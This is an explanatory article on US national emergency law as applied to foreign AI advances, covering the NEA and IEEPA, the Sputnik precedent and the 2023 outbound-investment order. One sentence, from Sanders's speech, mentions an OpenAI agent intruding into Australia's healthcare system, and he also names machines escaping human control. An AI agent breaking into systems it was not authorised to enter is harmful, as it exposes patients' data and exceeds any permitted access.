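# Foreign AI breakthroughs as grounds for declaring a national emergency

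## What does it mean to declare a national emergency over another country's AI?

A national emergency declaration is a formal act by a head of state or government that gives the government legal powers it lacks in ordinary times. Governments declare emergencies after attacks, epidemics and natural disasters, but American presidents declare them far more often to impose sanctions on foreigners. A sudden advance in artificial intelligence (AI) by a rival state or a foreign company raises the question of whether a government should declare an emergency in response.

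On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under American law (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and the bill that Sanders wanted passed had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The bill, which Congress could pass as ordinary legislation, would ban superintelligent AI permanently, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to the same end (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

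Sanders was not talking about a rival's advance either. The dangers he named, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), were those of AI in general: machines that escape human control, millions of lost jobs, and damage to privacy, children and democratic institutions. One of his examples even ran the other way. In Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cites an intrusion into Australia's healthcare system by an AI agent from OpenAI, an American company. For the Australians, the foreign AI was American. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* carried a line under its headline about Sanders calling on Donald Trump to act, but every demand in the passages it quoted is a demand on Congress. (“Mr. President”, in a Senate speech, means the presiding officer.)

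So Sanders used "emergency" to convey urgency. Politicians often do this, and it can be effective politics. Gioino read the speech as a preview of what Democrats, who had just won both chambers, would attempt in January. A legal declaration, by contrast, changes what officials may lawfully do, even if most citizens never hear of it. A mobilisation is a large government effort in spending, research and institutions, such as a decade of building laboratories and training engineers, and it may happen with or without a declaration.

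### How an American president declares one

Many countries' constitutions allow a head of state who declares an emergency to suspend some or all of citizens' rights. The US Constitution, by contrast, gives the president no express emergency powers, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* by Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. The president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress and are spread across 137 provisions of law. They exist because nobody can legislate in advance for a crisis that nobody expected, and a two-chamber legislature may take too long to act once the crisis has arrived.

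The governing statute is the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976. Congress passed it after a Senate committee, formed in 1973, discovered that four old emergencies were still in force. As Becky Little recounts, they were Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, one of Harry Truman's, and two of Richard Nixon's. The Act ended all four and set up a procedure for new ones, which the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2009) lays out:

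1. The president declares the emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette.
2. The president names the powers. No emergency power is available “unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law” that officials will use, either in the declaration or in a later order.
3. The president reports to Congress, for every six months of the emergency, what the government has spent on using those powers.
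4. Each chamber of Congress meets at least every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
5. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president, in the 90 days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends that notice to Congress.

George W. Bush's proclamation of 14 September 2001 illustrates the procedure. Bush declared that an emergency had existed since the attacks three days earlier, and he listed nine sections of law, all from the parts of the code that deal with the armed forces and the Coast Guard. The proclamation helped him call up troops but didn't let him freeze terrorists' bank accounts, so he signed a separate order for that later the same month.

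Freezing accounts falls under a second statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions. IEEPA matters most for a breakthrough abroad because it adds its own test to the NEA's procedure. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the president must be dealing with an “unusual and extraordinary threat” to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. The source of the threat must lie “in whole or substantial part outside the United States”, and the president must declare a national emergency over that particular threat.

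Under the next subsection, the IEEPA powers “may not be exercised for any other purpose”, and a president who wants to use them against a new threat needs a new declaration. Suppose a president declares an emergency over one country's military use of AI, and a year later a company in a different country releases a model that can break into banks. The old declaration does not cover the new danger, at least on the face of the text.

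Even if a president had declared Sanders's emergency, it would have fitted IEEPA's foreign-source requirement badly, because his main complaint was about American companies. The NEA has no such requirement, so a president could declare an emergency over domestic AI under the NEA alone and then look for a usable power elsewhere among the 137.

### How the test works in practice

Congress did not define "emergency" in the NEA and left the finding to the president, so the requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary" threat can be easier to meet than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (2025) records that in April 2025 Trump declared an emergency and announced tariffs on most imports under IEEPA. The threat he named was the country's trade imbalances, which were neither new nor sudden.

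A closer parallel to AI is the emergency over the electricity grid, announced on 26 August 2026 in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). *Trump Declares National Emergency to Protect Power Systems From Foreign Threats* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House's description of the threat as “bulk-power systems produced abroad that may present national security vulnerabilities”. The order bars Americans from buying or installing foreign grid equipment, including software, if the transaction risks giving someone unauthorised access. The quoted description refers to possible vulnerabilities and does not mention any past attack. If possible vulnerabilities are enough to justify an emergency over grid equipment, a president's lawyers could easily make the same argument about a foreign AI model.

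Courts rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists. When judges do stop a president, they tend to focus on whether the power he invoked covers what he wants to do. Goitein gives the example of Joe Biden's attempt in 2022 to cancel student debt with emergency powers. The Supreme Court held that the power he had invoked allowed only smaller changes to loan terms. The Court also ruled on Trump's IEEPA tariffs on 20 February 2026, according to Textiles and Trade (2026), a trade law blog. The following month, Trump notified Congress that the trade emergency itself would continue for another year, according to the House record on Congress.wiki (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019) also mentions “little case law” on how the NEA relates to other statutes.

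Congress has not been much of a check either, partly because of a change in the NEA's wording. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. Since 1985 they have needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Both chambers voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recalls, and they fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* also cites earlier reports that found no evidence of Congress properly conducting the six-monthly reviews.

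Emergencies also expire after a year, but presidents avoid this by signing a short notice. Trump (2026) did so in January to continue his emergency over the International Criminal Court for one year. Bush's emergency over the 2001 attacks was renewed for the 25th consecutive time in September 2026. The oldest emergency listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) is Jimmy Carter's November 1979 order blocking Iranian government property, which is still in force. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, 25 emergencies have lasted ten years or more.

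About 50 national emergencies are now in force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50, of which Trump had declared 16. That count predates the grid emergency of August 2026, so 51 is a better guess if no others have begun or lapsed since. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, reported only 30 in force in February 2019, and Casey and Wilhelm (2022) found 40 in April 2022, of which 37 cited IEEPA.

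Goitein notes that presidents have treated IEEPA from the beginning as a general licence for sanctions, and that Congress has mostly gone along. Before 2019, only five emergencies did not rest on IEEPA, and all of them responded to a sudden event such as Hurricane Katrina. The term "national emergency" therefore covers both a hurricane and a decades-old freeze on Iranian property. Critics from quite different political camps dislike this. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents have tried to turn powers meant for unexpected crises into “blank checks”. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers “would tend to kindle emergencies”.

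A president would face few legal obstacles to declaring a national emergency over foreign AI. Declaring one over a Chinese model could probably be done in an afternoon, and the 2023 order on American investment in Chinese technology already rests on a declaration that concerns AI. It is harder to decide what sort of advance would justify one.

### What counts as a foreign breakthrough

A foreign breakthrough is a sudden advance in AI by a rival state or by a company based outside the country. A company may reveal the advance by releasing a product, or an intelligence service may detect it in secret. A breakthrough can take at least three forms, each of which threatens something different.

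The most obvious kind of breakthrough is a foreign system that can do something no system at home can do. A "model" is a trained program, and its "weights", or parameters, are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it responds. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. If a foreign frontier model moves ahead, analysts measure the capability gap in test scores or in months. A government that is behind may worry about weapons and codebreaking, or about losing export markets.

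A breakthrough can also consist of the same capability at a much lower cost, which lets many more people afford it. If a government had relied on high costs or restrictions on advanced chip sales to keep a technology in few hands, its policy would delay the technology's spread for less time than it had hoped. Domestic investors may also lose a great deal of money, but it is strange to call that a threat to national security.

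Another form is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot refuse users, watch for misuse or switch off the copies already in circulation, as it could if it had kept the weights private. Users can also often remove the safeguards. An open-weight release therefore makes a capability available to everyone at once, including criminals and the developer's rivals, and it can matter even if the model is not at the frontier. A single release can take more than one form. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was both cheap to use and free to download.

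How a government responds to any of these will depend partly on what it thinks the other side will do next. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. Suppose one government sees a foreign breakthrough and, for defensive reasons, restricts exports and spends heavily on military AI. The other sees a hostile power trying to hold it back, and does the same. AI adds to the problem because a model that finds flaws in software can be used both to repair networks and to attack them, so outsiders cannot easily tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. The result may be a race in which each side speeds up, and may cut safety work, because it fears the other will get there first.

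People disagree about what makes a foreign AI breakthrough dangerous. Some think falling behind is itself the danger, because power is relative, a lead in AI may compound, and a government that waits for visible harm will act too late. Others think only advances that can hurt people directly are dangerous, whichever country is ahead. Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, a foreign company releases by far the best medical model in the world. This leaves the country well behind, but the main effect at home is better medicine. In the second, a foreign laboratory publishes the weights of a mediocre model that is very good at shutting down hospitals' computers. Hospitals are then at risk even though the country is not meaningfully behind. IEEPA's wording could cover both cases, since a threat to the economy is enough, so a government has to decide on other grounds whether being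 behind is an emergency or whether only certain advances are.

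## How did the United States respond to Sputnik?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the American reaction is the best-known case of a government responding to suddenly finding itself behind. Fear led the United States to spend money on science, but it also helped to produce a large missile force, justified in part by Soviet missiles that did not exist. People have since called many foreign advances a "Sputnik moment", including DeepSeek's R1. They often mean it as encouragement, referring to the partly true story that America was frightened, spent money on science and won.

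### A calm president and a worried country

The launch did not surprise American intelligence. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reminded his colleagues that analysts had expected the Soviets to be able to launch a satellite at any time after November 1957, which was about a month after the actual launch.

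The rocket was more worrying than the satellite. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and carried little more than a radio transmitter, but it was launched by a version of the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviets had announced their first successful ICBM test that August. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the council that the Soviets were more advanced in long-range rocketry than the government had believed. The Americans had kept their own satellite project separate from their missile work and had given the missiles priority.

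President Dwight Eisenhower tried to calm the public. On 9 October, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). He said that the American satellite had never been part of a race, and that its budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million because the scientists wanted better instruments and tracking stations. Nobody had asked for money to speed it up, he said. He conceded that the Soviets had shown they had a very powerful rocket.

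Eisenhower took the same position in private. At the council meeting, Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried about drawing the whole scientific community into a race to do everything before the Russians did. Eisenhower told everyone to say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, who ran the US Information Agency, wondered whether the country should try to make the next big breakthrough, perhaps by reaching the moon, though he said he wasn't sure he believed this himself. Eisenhower replied that the United States could not try to beat the Russians in every field of research.

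The public's alarm surprised the administration, according to NASA's historical notes, and the National Archives describes politicians and ordinary Americans demanding more money for the military and for science education. On 3 November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and on 6 December the rocket for the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad. The United States reached orbit on 31 January 1958 with Explorer 1, launched on an Army rocket.

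### The Gaither report and Johnson's hearings

Some of the pressure on Eisenhower came from his own advisers. In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council had authorised a study of whether the federal government should build shelters against nuclear attack. H. Rowan Gaither chaired the study, and more than ninety people worked on it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. By the time they reported in November, they had widened the question to all of American nuclear defence.

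According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Gaither told Eisenhower on 4 November that an attack could destroy the American bomber force on the ground, that Soviet ICBMs would increase this danger by 1959, and that a war might kill or injure up to half the population. The panel wanted more missiles, better-protected bombers and possibly shelters. The full programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for shelters, when the annual defence budget was around $38 billion.

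Eisenhower agreed that the bombers needed dispersing. But he told the panel that although democracies could apparently rouse themselves only in a crisis, "we do not think government by crisis is the right process". He wanted a plan that the public would support for decades. He also rejected a Manhattan Project for missiles, because his advisers thought that taking missile work away from the armed services would slow it down.

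The full council heard the report three days later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that if Americans built shelters and their European allies could not, the United States could write those allies off. Eisenhower asked for neither panic nor complacency, and conceded that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful. He also thought it would be interesting to see how long the morning's discussion stayed secret. The Washington Post described the report about six weeks later, on 20 December.

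Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had by then opened hearings in the Preparedness Subcommittee. CIA officials testified there about Soviet capabilities on 26 and 27 November, according to the CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* (1957). In January 1958 the subcommittee issued 17 recommendations, including faster missile production and better protection for the bombers. The hearings also gave the opposition party a public platform, and the two parties argued over missile strength until after the 1960 election.

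### Did Eisenhower declare an emergency?

Eisenhower did not declare a national emergency over Sputnik, and one was already in force. Truman had declared it on 16 December 1950, during the Korean War, citing "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression", as quoted in another State Department *Editorial Note*.

The fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, but nobody ended the 1950 emergency. When peace with Japan had allowed Truman to end the emergencies of 1939 and 1941, he specified in the proclamation that it did not affect the 1950 emergency (Truman, in *Termination of National Emergencies*). The U.S. Senate committee whose work led to the NEA found that emergency still in force in 1973 and listed none declared by Eisenhower. The committee listed only emergencies that had not been ended, so it could in principle have left out one that Eisenhower declared and ended. But no one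 proposed declaring an emergency at the three White House meetings described above.

Soviet communism had legally been a national emergency in the United States for almost seven years before Sputnik, so Eisenhower could use many emergency powers without a new declaration. However, he probably had little need for them. The New York Times' *President Proclaims a National Emergency* (1950) reported that most of the powers Truman had released were nominal or concerned particular facilities, such as wartime plants and airfields. Truman's most critical powers for mobilising industry came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed as ordinary legislation in September 1950.

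At the meeting of 7 November 1957, Eisenhower asked whether the Gaither panel wanted to impose economic controls. He was sceptical because his administration had abolished controls when it took office. John McCloy, a banker on the advisory panel, doubted that improving the bombers and air defences would require any.

### New agencies and an education law

The government reorganised its military and space programmes. In February 1958 the defence secretary created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced military projects that the services had been fighting over. In July, Congress passed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, which opened on 1 October. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower and his science adviser, James Killian, discussing whether to move the Army's rocket group to NASA and expecting the Army to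 object.

The United States spent much more on science and space after Sputnik. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million in the 1958 fiscal year to about $134 million in 1959. NASA received roughly $330 million for its first year and more than $5 billion for 1965, but most of the later growth paid for the moon programme. John F. Kennedy proposed that programme in 1961 in response to a second shock, when the Soviets put the first man in orbit.

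The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958, is the measure that sounds most like an emergency declaration. Its opening section, in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), reads: "The present emergency demands that additional and more adequate educational opportunities be made available." A few lines later it refers to "the present educational emergency". The Act authorised:

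- $295 million over four years for low-interest student loans, with special consideration for students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or modern languages, and for good students who wanted to teach in schools. Borrowers who became full-time schoolteachers could have up to half their debt cancelled.
- $75 million a year for school laboratories, equipment and supervision in science, mathematics and languages.
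- 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years, mainly to produce more university teachers.
- Smaller sums for testing pupils, training school counsellors and teaching foreign languages.

Leaving out the fellowships, for which Congress set no fixed sum, these items come to about $744 million over four years.

Congress authorised the money by ordinary statute, so none of this depended on emergency powers. The Act used the word "emergency" to explain why Congress was acting. Section 102 even limited the government's power by forbidding federal officials to control what schools taught or how they ran themselves. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*, called the Act "an emergency undertaking to be terminated after four years", but Congress extended it.

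### The missile gap

The other large result of the alarm was the belief in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. In December 1957 the CIA's *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), a special intelligence estimate, projected that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ones were ready for use, and 500 within two or three years. A briefing version, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, put these dates between mid-1960 and mid-1962. According to a footnote in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), analysts had "arbitrarily" defined a substantial force as 500 ICBMs, and then estimated how soon the Soviets could reach that number.

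In February 1960, the intelligence agencies approved an estimate that revised their forecasts. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints an internal CIA history that compares those forecasts with later analysis of how many launchers had existed.

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
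| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The analysts had seen missile tests and assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of these first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in 1959 that mass production was under way.

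Several findings cast doubt on the estimates of Soviet missile strength. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet missile tests by the summer of 1959 but found only 25, so it concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a 500-missile force would need up to half a million construction workers, but nobody could find traces of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were failing to collect the evidence, which was hard to refute because spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union.

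Bird and Bird, two former CIA analysts, point out that the military services' forecasts tended to match their interests. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted the largest one, while the Army and Navy predicted the smallest.

Lowering the estimates of Soviet missile strength was politically awkward. Defence secretary Neil McElroy testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one advantage in missiles. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. On 29 January 1960 Johnson called in Allen Dulles and demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Dulles replied that the evidence had improved, but senators were sceptical. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap that autumn and won the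 presidency.

Satellites settled the question of how many ICBMs the Soviets had. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to Gresham, the June 1961 estimate still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBMs. In September the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut this to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. The September estimate also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The true number was 91, so the analysts were quite accurate once they could see the launchers.

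The Soviet threat was real, though. The September estimate also credited the Soviets with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, while American fears had centered on intercontinental missiles.

The United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union from 1961 at the latest, and probably from 1959. It went ahead with its build-up anyway, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs. Gresham reports that the head of the bomber command wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, about ten times what the government built.

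Sputnik only partly explains this build-up. Eisenhower told the Gaither panel that serious American work on ballistic missiles had begun in 1954 and 1955, when lighter warheads became feasible. Bird and Bird credit the Soviet successes of 1957 with starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and the corrected estimate of 1961 with allowing the government to buy weapons more rationally. On their account, a build-up was already coming, and the alarm made it larger and faster.

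The effect of the American build-up on the Soviets is less certain. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) judged that they were not trying to match American numbers, but by October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. The American build-up probably contributed to this expansion, but the Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may have too, and some expansion might have happened anyway.

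### Cooperation in the same years

Both governments took part in the International Geophysical Year, a joint scientific programme that included Sputnik, and the Soviets offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites. Quarles told the National Security Council that the government was looking for a good reason to refuse, because American instruments were better and the United States stood to lose more than it gained.

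The talks on nuclear testing achieved more. On 1 July 1958 scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. In August, less than a year after Sputnik, they agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped that autumn. The pause lasted until 1961. New data soon showed that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover them.

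The United States also quietly accepted satellite overflight. American officials wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, but were unsure whether other countries would accept satellites passing overhead. Sputnik crossed nearly every country on earth and nobody protested, which made it easier for the United States to fly its own satellites. According to NASA, Quarles told Eisenhower on 8 October 1957 that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. He approved the CIA's satellite programme in February 1958, and its satellites later ended the missile scare that Sputnik had helped to start.

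### Does Sputnik show that alarm works?

The alarm over Sputnik arguably helped American education. The House of Representatives had voted down federal aid for building schools in July 1957, but little more than a year later Congress passed a much broader education law. Supporters of federal aid had argued for it for years, and Sputnik gave them a reason that their opponents found hard to reject. The loans and laboratories would have been worth having even if the alarm had been entirely false, because the country would still have gained more physicists and Russian speakers.

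Missiles are different because their value depends on what the other side has. If the Soviets had only four launchers, a force designed to answer hundreds was mostly waste, and it gave them a reason to build more. The best defence of the build-up is that it was insurance. The Soviets were secretive and boastful, American bombers were vulnerable on the ground, and a government that underestimated Soviet forces might not have had time to catch up. This is a reasonable argument for some extra missiles in 1958, but it is much weaker after September 1961, when the government knew it was ahead.

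Neither the education programme nor the missile programme needed a new emergency declaration. Congress funded both through ordinary legislation, and the new agencies came from a statute and a defence secretary's order. Truman's emergency was in force throughout, so the case doesn't prove that a government without emergency powers would have managed as well. But Congress had to renew the Education Act after four years, while Truman's emergency had no expiry date and its powers lasted until the National Emergencies Act ended them in 1978.

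## What did the 2023 US order on investment in China declare to be an emergency?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023, declaring a national emergency over China's technological progress in general. He did this to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The emergency, which is still in force, is partly about foreign AI, but no foreign breakthrough prompted it, and Biden did not tie it to any particular model, company or event.

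### What Biden found

IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so Biden had to begin by describing one. In *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023), he found that "countries of concern" were pursuing "comprehensive, long-term strategies" to advance technologies that matter for their armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance and hacking. He added that these countries remove the barriers between civilian and defence industries, so they may soon put commercial advances to military use. He argued that rapid progress in chips, quantum technology and AI could give them better weapons and help them break codes.

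Besides providing money, a well-known American investor lends a young company its reputation, helps with management, and introduces the company to customers, recruits and other investors. Biden found that countries of concern were exploiting these benefits, or could. He set out to restrict only certain investments because, he said, open investment is a cornerstone of American economic policy.

In the legal finding, which comes last, the threat is the "advancement by countries of concern in sensitive technologies and products" that are critical for those military and intelligence purposes. American investments only "risk exacerbating this threat". The lawyers probably chose this framing so that the order could restrict Americans under IEEPA, a law about foreign dangers. A threat that consisted of American investors' behaviour would have had its source at home.

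A country is a "country of concern" only if the president has listed it in the order's annex and identified it as pursuing a long-term strategy of this kind to counter American capabilities in a way that threatens national security. Biden listed only China, along with Hong Kong and Macau.

A foreign breakthrough is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this emergency. Biden declared the emergency over Chinese progress in August 2023, when American companies had the strongest AI models. If a French company released the best model in the world tomorrow, the order would not apply to it.

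Because the order declared Chinese progress itself to be the threat, a president who wanted further restrictions after a Chinese breakthrough could probably issue another order under the 2023 emergency instead of declaring a new one. Presidents often do this with old sanctions emergencies. The breakthrough would have to matter for military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber purposes, as most frontier models arguably do.

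### The earlier orders on Chinese technology

Presidents had used IEEPA against Chinese technology before. In May 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in telecoms and computing equipment, and let the Commerce Department block purchases of such equipment. He named no company, but most people took the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to be the main target. In November 2020 he declared another emergency over Chinese companies that supplied China's military while raising money from American investors, and barred Americans from buying those companies' shares. Biden revised that ban in 2021 and extended it to surveillance technology. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Treasury Department Issues Long-Awaited Proposed Rule On Outbound Investment Screening* (2024), lists the resulting sanctions among the measures that preceded the 2023 order.

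The declared threat became more general with each order. In 2019 it was equipment that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage inside the United States, and in 2020 it was a group of companies tied to the Chinese military. In 2023 it was progress in whole fields of technology, including work by companies with no known military customers.

### How the investment rule works

Biden's order directed the Treasury to write regulations after taking public comments, so it restricted nobody on the day he signed it. According to the Treasury's timeline, the final rule came out on 28 October 2024 and took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration.

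The rule has two tiers. If an investment could add to the threat, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury, generally within 30 days of completing the deal. If the technology poses a "particularly acute" threat, the investor may not invest. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) points out that officials do not review each deal, although they do review some foreign purchases of American companies. Investors have to find out what the Chinese company does and decide which tier applies. The Treasury can later cancel a prohibited deal or make the investor sell.

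*Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists the kinds of investment that are covered. They include buying a stake in a company, making it a loan that can convert into a stake, setting up a joint venture, building a new operation in China, and putting money into a foreign fund that is likely to invest in such companies. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are some fund commitments of $2 million or less.

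For AI, the tier depends on the system's purpose and how much computing its developer used to train it. Computing is counted in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The first three rows below show the limits for a prohibition, as given in Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*.

| What the Chinese company develops | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
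| AI designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | No investment |
| AI trained with more than 10^25 operations | No investment |
| AI trained with more than 10^24 operations, using mainly biological sequence data | No investment |
| AI designed partly for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, if no row above applies | Notification |
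| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing networks for weaknesses, or controlling robots | Notification |
| Any other AI trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notification |

A rough calculation shows where a large language model would fall. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or word fragment, of training text. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time on 15 trillion tokens:

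6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's published figures for the model underlying R1, 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion training tokens, come to about 3.3 × 10^24 computing operations. This is well above the limit for notification but only about a third of the limit for a prohibition. Unless DeepSeek had military or surveillance uses in mind, an American could therefore buy a stake in it and tell the Treasury afterwards.

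### A $92,478 investment in a robotics company

The only investment for which the Treasury has announced a penalty was much smaller. Amidi LLC is the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley organisation that helps start-ups. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi owned invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots.

The rule covered the deal even though the fund was Chinese, because an American company must notify the Treasury of a deal by a foreign entity it controls if the deal would have been notifiable had the American company made it directly. Noematrix was an unlisted Chinese company working on AI, and its technology probably put the deal in the notification tier. The Treasury did not specify which provision applied, but The Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests the clause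 on AI for controlling robots. The small sum did not exempt the deal, because the current rule has no general minimum.

Amidi therefore had until about 19 May 2025 to file a notification, but did not file one. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring and in July 2026 fined Amidi $200,000, more than twice the value of the investment. The fine was for failing to report the investment, which itself appears to have been legal, as National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes.

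### Three renewals in almost the same words

Biden first renewed the emergency on 6 August 2024, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2024). The emergency was almost a year old, but investors had no duties under it yet because the Treasury was still working on the final rule.

Trump continued the emergency on 6 August 2025 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2025) and again on 3 August 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*). The three notices differ only in their dates, a missing hyphen, and Biden's use of "I declared" where Trump refers to "the President". All three repeat the original reasoning about long-term strategies and American investments, and none names China or contains the words "artificial intelligence".

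Between these notices, the presidency passed to the other party, the rule took effect, and DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors and politicians. By August 2026 Congress had also passed its own law on the subject. Officials may have considered these changes and decided to leave them out, since the NEA requires only a notice that the emergency will continue. But an emergency based on a long-term strategy is easy to renew, because the president need only find that the strategy continues. A declaration over a particular breakthrough would become harder to justify once American companies had caught up or security teams had fixed the weakness it exposed.

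### Congress puts the programme into ordinary law

The Congressional Research Service dates Congress's efforts to restrict outbound investment to 2016. It says Congress dropped or weakened such proposals in a 2018 law on foreign investment, partly because of pressure from business. Biden's order followed several failed attempts at legislation, according to Blank Rome's *The COINS Act*.

On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The COINS Act keeps the two tiers and places them in the Defense Production Act, the same 1950 law that gave Truman his most important powers over industry. It also:

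- adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern;
- adds supercomputing and other high-performance computing, and hypersonic systems, to the technologies;
- lets the Treasury add further technologies;
- requires the government to work with other countries on similar rules;
- requires annual reports to Congress, the first by June 2027.

In *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*, White & Case expects the longer list of countries to have little practical effect because existing sanctions already restrict business with the added countries. Venezuela under Maduro is one of the additions, but American forces had captured him by the time the Treasury proposed its new rule, and the Treasury notes in the rule that his regime no longer exists.

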